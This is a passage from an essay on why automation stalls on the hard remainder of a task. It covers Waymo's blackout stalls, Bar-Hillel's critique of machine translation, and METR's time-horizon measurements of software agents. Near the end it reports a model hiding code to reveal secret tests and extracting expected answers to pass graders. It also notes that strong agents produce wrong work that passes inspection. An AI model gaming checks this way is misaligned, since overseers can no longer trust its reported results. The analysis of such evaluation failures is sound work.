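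Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help rose well above their usual level. Agents fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company, citing trade secrets, at first declined to say how many cars had stalled.

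Three weeks later Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC its numbers. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED and SFCTA, the county transport authority, both report 1,500 stalled cars, but that is roughly the number of stops. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the rest. Waymo adds that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

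The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and the software handled those crossings fairly well, but the service had a bad effect on the city. SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one of them waited 53 minutes. Since July 2026, state law has required an answer within 30 seconds.

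Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That is fair, since the cars waited for confirmation as designed. But they needed confirmation because Waymo didn't yet trust the software to decide alone in every case. On an ordinary day, the staff handled confirmations so well that few people outside the company would have noticed this limit.

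A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen to a team that is normally idle half the time. Suppose 70 agents can each answer one request a minute, and the whole fleet normally sends 35 a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 70 should arrive in the same minute only about once in 30 years. Now suppose a power cut leaves 300 cars in one city needing confirmation after every two minutes of driving. Without delays, they would send 150 extra requests a minute. If the agents keep half their time for the rest of the fleet, they can answer only 35 of these a minute. The queue stops growing only when about 230 of the 300 cars are standing still, each waiting between six and seven minutes for an answer.

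One such hour a year would add at most 9,000 requests to a normal total of over 18 million, or about 0.05%. A manager who planned from the yearly average would see no reason to hire more staff. Waymo plans in more detail, by city and time of day, but blackouts don't happen at regular times.

Smith noticed in the pictures from that night that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so agents may have to free certain cars before others can move. If agents handle requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that is still blocked.

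Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and can now mark a whole region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told city supervisors that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent the same queue, but it also removes a human check. If agents used to catch a few wrong decisions at dark lights, the cars will now act on those decisions unless the software has improved enough to avoid them.

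A different emergency could cause a similar surge. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might take down the phone network along with the traffic lights. Adding more agents would not help then, and hundreds of cars would need somewhere to stop at the same time.

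### Keeping the car away from trouble

The operator can also restrict where and when the car drives, so that it never encounters the situation. It can do this in response to a storm forecast, a closure on the map, a busy hour or a regulator's order. Waymo did this with its flood maps and freeway limits. Such restrictions cost some business, but often not much. After California's freeway ban, Waymo told CBS News that it was still serving over half a million trips a week on surface streets.

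A limit on where the car drives works only if it takes effect before the car reaches the hazard. SFist reports that Waymo imposed its flood restrictions only after water had swept an empty car into a creek. Setting restrictions in advance means closing many roads that stay dry. If a company closes a road to its cars when a flood is 5% likely, and the forecasts are accurate, 19 of every 20 such closures will be unnecessary. A higher threshold would interrupt fewer rides but let more cars drive into floodwater.

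Restrictions by hour are easier to plan because organisers announce most big events. Even so, CBS News lists traffic disruption during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks among Waymo's problems in 2026. Emergencies happen without warning, and the city's fire and emergency departments want to send their "avoid the area" alerts straight into Waymo's software. At a hearing in March, the company wouldn't commit to this.

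### When one person can cover many machines

Without such workarounds, a system that does 99% of a job may be worth much less than 99% as much as one that does all of it. In an invented example, a lender automates mortgage approval, and each application has to pass 30 checks. Each check has a 5% chance of turning up something odd, such as irregular income or a former spouse who still part-owns the house. Software that handles every ordinary check does 95% of the checks, but only 21% of applications contain nothing odd, so a person has to deal with the other 79%. That person may need to read the whole file because one requirement often depends on another. The customer also doesn't get an instant decision.

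When most jobs contain something odd, most of the value of automation comes from handling the odd part. The same is true of a car if one trip in 100 will need a driver and nobody knows which, so she has to sit in it on every trip. Better software would make her work easier, but the company would still have to pay her, and a commuter who had to stay ready to drive still wouldn't have the hour to herself.

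The calculation changes if one person can cover many cars. Roughly,

cars per person = *u* / (*r* × *s*)

where *r* is the number of requests per car per hour, *s* is the time an answer takes in hours, and *u* is the share of the time a person can be busy without causing long waits. If a car sends two requests an hour, an answer takes one minute and *u* is one half, a person can cover 15 cars. By the earlier estimate, Waymo has one agent for about 14 moving cars, where a taxi firm would need 14 drivers. (Waymo also employs roadside crews and many other people, so its total saving in labour is smaller.)

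The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which they didn't in San Francisco. It also assumes that someone new to the situation can understand it quickly and that the car can wait. Both are usually true when the car needs help choosing a lane past roadworks, but not when a child runs into the road. At 65 mph a car travels 29 metres a second, and Waymo's agents take "a matter of seconds" to answer. Waymo accordingly says that its cars' requests for help aren't meant for avoiding collisions.

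People can stand in for the software only when they have time to respond. A safe stop gives them more time, which is why one agent can serve many taxis at city speeds. Stopping safely is harder on a freeway, so the software has to handle more situations by itself. Remote help might let a company use software for years that can't interpret an officer's gestures, as long as the software detects the difficulty and waits. It wouldn't help with software that reacts badly when a car in the next lane suddenly swerves.

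### Leaving people only the hard cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with dividing work this way, using the example of people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they didn't know how to automate. Those people lose skill because they no longer practise on the easy cases. When something goes wrong, they must also work out what the machine has been doing before they can help. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

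People are bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens, which is one of the problems she described. Waymo avoids it by having its agents wait for questions, so they know very little about the car's situation when one arrives. An agent joins for a few seconds, answers and returns to the pool, and Waymo measures both correctness and handling time. This probably works well for most questions. In Austin, however, the software correctly stopped a car, which then made an illegal pass after a one-word answer from an agent who had just joined.

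Waymo has also built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. The first agent who needs it will be doing a stressful job they have only practiced, with traffic passing the car at 65 mph. Waymo retrains its agents every six months, which is roughly what Bainbridge would advise, but a simulation can prepare them only for emergencies its designers thought of.

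Better software makes this harder. If it learns to handle the easy questions itself, agents will get fewer requests, and a larger share of them will be difficult. The company will be tempted to cut staff as average demand falls, but it may still need as many agents during a blackout.

### A percentage earned with help

A success rate measured on a service like this belongs to the cars, the staff and the restrictions together. Suppose *q* is how often per mile a car meets something that its software would get wrong alone. Let *d* be the share of those cases in which the software recognises the difficulty and asks for help, and *h* the share of requests that get a correct answer in time. Then

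failures per mile = *q* × [(1 − *d*) + *d* × (1 − *h*)].

If *q* is one in 1,000 and both *d* and *h* are 99% (invented numbers), the service fails about once in 50,000 miles. Its success rate is 99.998%, compared with 99.9% for the software alone. The staff have added about 1.7 nines, but the published percentage would be the same if better software had added them.

If a surge of requests cuts *h* to 50%, the service fails once in about 2,000 miles, 25 times as often as before. One such hour a year would raise the annual number of failures by only about 0.3%, so the yearly percentage would barely change. Even with perfect help, the service would fail at least once in 100,000 miles on average, because the staff can't step in when the software doesn't request help, as happened at the Phoenix ramp closures.

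For a passenger, a task is solved if the car reliably reaches the destination and nobody gets hurt. Waymo is close to that on the streets it serves, on most days. By the definition used here, running such a service can count as engineering work even while the software lacks a capability, because a company can estimate what more agents, vans and weather alerts will cost. But these measures only reduce the need for the missing capability. To tell whether a company is supplying the capability or avoiding the need for it, outsiders would have to know how many requests for help the cars make per mile in each type of situation, and whether that number is falling. All seven companies declined to give these figures.

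## Other tasks: machine translation and software agents

Nobody can yet check whether step 2 holds for driverless cars, because their makers are still working on the remaining failures. Translation programs are decades older, and we know what became of the failures their first engineers couldn't fix. Software agents are much newer, but researchers' measurements give some idea of how the agents' failures are distributed.

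### Bar-Hillel and the "few" remaining problems

When MIT held the first conference on machine translation in 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who later named the first-step fallacy, was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on the subject. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full-time. Bar-Hillel visited almost all the American research centres that autumn and found many people convinced that there would soon be a working system.

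They had some reason to think so, because their programs turned Russian into rough English that an expert could often understand and use. But Bar-Hillel replied in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that researchers had solved only the simplest problems, "whereas the 'few' remaining problems were the harder ones". He offered to find or invent Russian sentences that would defeat any program they proposed.

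He also thought the way people counted progress misled them. In his example, 12 or 13 words of a 20-word Russian sentence have more than one possible English translation, which allows a few tens of thousands of versions of the sentence. Suppose a program settles all but four of the words and leaves three options for each of those. Only 3⁴ = 81 versions remain, so the program has eliminated more than 99% of the possible versions. But the number of undecided words has fallen by only about two thirds, and a program that picks the last four at random has a 1 in 81 chance of getting the whole sentence right.

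Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for this mistake. People who have done 80% of a job expect the other 20% to take a quarter of the effort they've already put in. He expected it to take many times that effort, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

### Why he disliked 95%

Translation researchers had a slogan, "95%", for output that reads smoothly but isn't always right. Bar-Hillel thought such output was worse than clumsy output. If a program prints three possible English words wherever it is unsure, the reader can see which parts are uncertain. Fluent text doesn't show this, so someone might act on a mistake.

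He saw the same danger in specialised glossaries. A Russian word in a chemistry paper nearly always has one meaning, so a chemistry glossary removes many errors. In the rare paper where the word means something else, the program will still use the usual meaning, and the translation may make sense but be wrong. The glossary can therefore make the remaining errors harder to notice.

His alternative was a partnership in which the program offers options and a human *post-editor* chooses among them. This is more cautious than remote assistance for driverless cars, because the editor reads everything and doesn't rely on the program to detect when human help is needed.

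### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel had what he considered almost a proof that part of the task was impossible. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), which he attached to the survey, uses a short passage about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." An English reader knows at once that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A translator has to know it too, because the two kinds of pen have different names in most other languages.

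Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out. A programmer could add a special rule for boxes and pens, but its futility "would show itself in the next example". In effect, he was asking for a fix that would also work on sentences the programmer hadn't thought of.

Bar-Hillel considered two replies. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start the field, had suggested that a program could settle any word's meaning by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel said this worked only for intelligent readers. John's story doesn't mention the size of anything, so a program could read every word and still lack the relevant fact.

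His colleagues usually replied instead that the machine should be given the facts. That would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He added that storing facts wouldn't be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

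He admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occur, and accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. In the terms used for cars, he had shown a per-encounter failure rate of nearly 100% without knowing the exposure. His practical conclusion didn't depend on the exposure, because if such sentences turn up at all and nobody can say where, a customer who wants human-quality translation has to pay someone to check every text.

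### What happened to the hard sentences

Bar-Hillel looked right for at least 35 years. In *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, Nirenburg (1996) wrote that the best commercial programs still relied on "brawn", meaning huge handmade dictionaries and grammars. Quality depended on the amount of this descriptive work, and hardly at all on the theory behind it. Eurotra, a large European project, had ended without producing a realistic translation system. Nirenburg remarked that the opinions he listed would not have seemed out of place around 1960.

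Some researchers had by then switched to statistics. A statistical translator learns from texts that exist in two languages, such as parliamentary records. It counts how often words and phrases in one language line up with those in the other, and combines these counts with counts of word sequences in the target language. Bar-Hillel had advised against choosing a word's meaning by frequency alone. Writing pens are far more common in most texts than playpens, so a program that relies on counts will usually choose the wrong meaning of "pen" in the sentence about John.

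Nirenburg called the first statistical results "rather modest". He expected statistical methods to fail eventually because language is open-ended, and thought that a shortage of bilingual text might send researchers back to explicit knowledge. But he allowed that translation might turn out like chess, where the best programs of the day contained little knowledge of strategy and still beat programs that contained more.

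Google launched a statistical translator in 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016. A neural translator represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so "pen" near "toy box" gets different numbers from "pen" near "ink". Large language models also learn from enormous amounts of text in a single language, which presumably includes a good deal about toddlers and playpens. The networks acquired a rough and incomplete version of Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, without anyone writing it, by learning to predict text.

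A language model's correct translation of John's story proves little, because the example is famous and the model's training text probably includes discussions of it. New sentences of the same sort are a better test. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, now long out of date, scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large set of sentences in which the reader needs everyday knowledge to tell what a word refers to. Guessing would have scored 50%, and by Bar-Hillel's argument a program without such knowledge should have done little better.

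### Is translation finished?

In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed that their system had matched human translators on Chinese news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then showed the same translations to professional translators, who preferred the human versions more strongly when they saw whole documents than when they saw single sentences. A translated sentence can read well by itself but call a company by a different name than an earlier sentence did, or use a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. As with cars, the size of the remaining gap depended on the unit of measurement, in this case sentences or documents.

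The 2024 findings of WMT, machine translation's main annual contest, have the subtitle *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. The 2025 contest deliberately used more difficult texts, and its findings have the subtitle *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. Systems still do worse in languages with little written material to learn from, and they mishandle references that run across a long document.

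Bar-Hillel's warning about fluency still applies. Modern machine translations are fluent even where they are wrong, so a reader who doesn't know the original language is unlikely to spot the mistakes. Translation agencies routinely use post-editors, who now correct much better drafts than the ones Bar-Hillel saw. An international standard has covered their work since 2017.

### How right was he?

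He was right about translation based on dictionaries and grammars. Decades of further work on that method didn't produce fully automatic translation of human quality, and he had explained in advance which sentences would cause the trouble.

He was wrong that no method could deal with those sentences. He had said that full automation was out of reach "not only in the near future but altogether", but his argument doesn't support "altogether". He showed that a translator needs knowledge of the world, but not that someone has to enter that knowledge by hand, which is what made the encyclopedia sound absurd. The approach that eventually worked also developed from the one he had singled out for criticism.

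By the definition used for cars, translation needed a new capability, since no affordable amount of dictionary work would have finished the job. But once researchers had neural networks, much of the later progress came from more text and more computing, which looks like ordinary engineering. In 1960 nobody could have estimated the cost or the date. A critic of driverless cars can point out that the hard remainder did defeat the original method. A defender can answer that people got past it anyway, without first working out a theory of common sense. (It's only one case, and translators had a cheap supply of training text that has no real equivalent for police hand signals.)

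### Measuring agents by the length of a task

If a translator gets 95% of sentences right and its errors are independent, it has an even chance of translating 13 or 14 sentences in a row without a mistake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, similarly measures software agents by the length of task they have an even chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a human.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. An agent's *50% horizon* is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its *80% horizon* is the shorter length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) mentions a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This means the agent has an even chance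 of completing a task that would take a skilled person about that long, not that it works unattended for nearly five hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires experienced programmers and security specialists to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. They come to each task cold, so a person who knew the project would probably be faster. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

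chance of success at length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)^*b*)

*T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 80% when (*t*/*T*₅₀)^*b* equals 0.25. The average steepness in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) works out to a *b* of about 0.87, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

### Ord's half-life

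The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He argued that a long task is a chain of steps, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't necessarily do a 16-hour one, even if the longer task might seem to be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour task has only a 25% chance of completing two in a row.

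If the agent fails at a constant rate *h* for every minute of human work, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is *e*^(−*ht*). Setting this to 0.5 and then to 0.8 gives

*T*₅₀ = −ln(0.5)/*h* and *T*₈₀ = −ln(0.8)/*h*,

so that

*T*₈₀/*T*₅₀ = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32.

We can check this roughly without logarithms, since an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work has a 0.8³ ≈ 51% chance of completing all three. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, in the same sense as a radioactive atom's.

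Under the model, high reliability looks a long way off. The task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is about a 70th of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and each further nine of reliability divides the length by ten. Ord calculated that each nine would take about two more years at the seven-month doubling time METR had found. Like Karpathy's similar march of nines, this estimate depends on exponential growth continuing.

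Ord thought people might not fail at a constant rate. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may have been better than software agents at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Or the pattern could be an illusion created by pooling strong and weak testers, because the weak ones fail early and the strong ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

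### The 80% horizons are too short

If the rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon for every agent. Here are METR's estimates for four models, including the GPT-5 figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | any | any | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
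| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 19% |

(The first three models took METR's original set of tasks, and Mythos Preview took a later one.)

All four are below 32%, and Opus 4.5 is far below. If it failed at a constant rate, its 50% horizon would imply that it fails about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's curve puts the figure at 20%.

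One explanation is that some tasks are beyond the agent whatever their length. Suppose a share *c* of all tasks is impossible for it, and it fails on the others at a constant rate. Then

*T*₈₀/*T*₅₀ = ln((1 − *c*)/0.8) / ln((1 − *c*)/0.5).

If *c* is 10%, this comes to 20%, which is close to the figures for GPT-5 and Mythos Preview. If *c* is 16%, it comes to 9%, the figure for Opus 4.5. So a fairly small group of impossible tasks would be enough to produce the pattern. But these shares are only the values that make the formula match the table, and other curves match it too.

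Ord had anticipated part of this in a footnote. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average over all of them falls off more slowly than an exponential curve, even if the rate is constant within each task. In February 2026 he gave up the constant rate as a description of the overall data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had been persuaded by a new analysis that fitted METR's results with a *Weibull* curve,

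chance of success = *e*^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

where *s* sets the time scale. If *k* is 1, this is the constant rate again. If *k* is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Every model came out below 1, mostly near 0.6, and the human testers came out at about 0.37. Better models had a lower risk throughout, but *k* had hardly changed over the years.

A falling risk per minute could mean that an agent is less likely to fail once it has understood the task. It could also mean that the agent fails early on hard tasks, so the later minutes come mostly from easier ones. We can't tell which from METR's success rates, because they measure whether the agent finished, not when it went wrong.

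The choice of curve hardly matters near 50%, but it matters a great deal at the high success rates a reliable agent needs. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes under a constant rate and about 50 seconds under a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6. METR's kind of curve fits the results slightly better than the Weibull and, by Ord's account, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concluded that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

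METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. By the rule of three, showing 99% success at one length would take 300 successes in a row on different tasks, more than METR's whole suite contains.

### How far to trust the fit

The 9% for Opus 4.5 may reflect METR's curve as much as the agent. In January METR (2026) cautioned that its 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't bend separately at each end. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the best fit becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the agent does no worse on short tasks. Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. He had expected the gap between its two horizons to show up as an unusually low *k*, but its *k* was similar to the other models', and he suspected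 noise.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with task length. He fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for an AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would fail 0.5% of 2-minute tasks and 7% of 30-minute ones, so the flat stretch is further evidence against a constant rate. It also makes three of the 80% horizons in the table less reliable, because they lie between 15 and 27 minutes, where a slight change in an agent's ability could move the horizon a long way.

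Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counts 14 tasks in the range of lengths that decided the leading models' horizons at the time, and suggests that a company could raise its score by training on cybersecurity contests. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, although neither model had changed (METR, 2026). The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that suite.

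### The same tasks fail every time

Results on individual tasks are more direct evidence that failures cluster, and they don't depend on the curve. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

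If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at these tasks, it would have succeeded on all six attempts or failed all six on only about 3% of them (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). The observed share was about two thirds. A 50% success rate here therefore mostly meant that the agent could do half the tasks and consistently failed the rest.

This affects what an operator can do about the failures. Suppose the operator can check the results and lets the agent try each task three times. If every attempt were a coin toss, at least one would succeed on 87.5% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the middle third, the figure is about 62.5%, because retrying doesn't help on tasks it always fails. But a company that could tell the three groups apart beforehand could give the agent only the tasks it always completes, much as Waymo keeps its cars off certain roads.

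Developers have also begun to report results from repeated attempts. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its newest model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. This standard is stricter than an average score and closer to what an employer needs, but it doesn't show whether the failures cluster on particular questions. If every question had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be about 91% per attempt. If the model failed the remaining questions on every attempt, its average would be 62.5%. The average score would show which case is closer to the truth.

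OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work are more informative. *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If agents failed at a constant rate over the course of a task, doubling its length would square the success rate, and they would have completed only 21% of the longer tasks, much less than the estimated 35%.

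Success depended more on the kind of work than on the length of the task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some kinds of work may involve longer tasks, but doubling the length lowered the success rate by only 11 percentage points.

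None of this shows that the consistent failures differ in kind from those developers have already fixed. Between March and October, OpenAI's estimate for the four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, so its agents could complete many tasks in the autumn that they had failed in the spring. If one model fails a task six times out of six, the next may still complete it reliably. This improvement supports step 2, at least for tasks of this sort.

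### When a success isn't one

METR can count successes easily because a program checks most of the answers, but an agent can sometimes satisfy the program without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In some submissions the model hid code that revealed the contents of the secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The model's horizon depended so heavily on how METR detected and counted such runs that the figure meant little.

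A stronger software agent can produce wrong work that passes inspection, much like the fluent mistranslations that Bar-Hillel worried about. A weak agent's failures are easier to notice because its program crashes or its answer is obviously wrong. If nobody looks closely, the stronger agent's measured success rate goes up, and its remaining failures are the hardest to find.

### Work without an answer key

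*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR published in November on a suite of longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, under Ord's original model, agents would gain a nine of reliability every 12 months instead of every two years.

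The models did much worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A plausible reason for the difference is that developers improve agents largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer in seconds, but it is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, where people may not agree on what counts as success and may have to wait months to find out. If this explains the difference, the failures at judgement remain because the method that fixed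 the other failures can't easily fix them, which is the situation step 2 rules out.

It's too early to be confident of that. These are a few tests from one organisation, and someone may find a workable way to score such tasks, just as translation researchers found a source of knowledge that Bar-Hillel hadn't thought of. But the gap seems to appear in everyday work too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares 80% horizons projected from METR's data with horizons based on what agents do inside companies. The projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples aren't very reliable, because the comparison mixes extrapolated scores with rough internal estimates. Still, a company that planned its staffing around the projected horizon could expect agents to fail far more often than one time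 in five.
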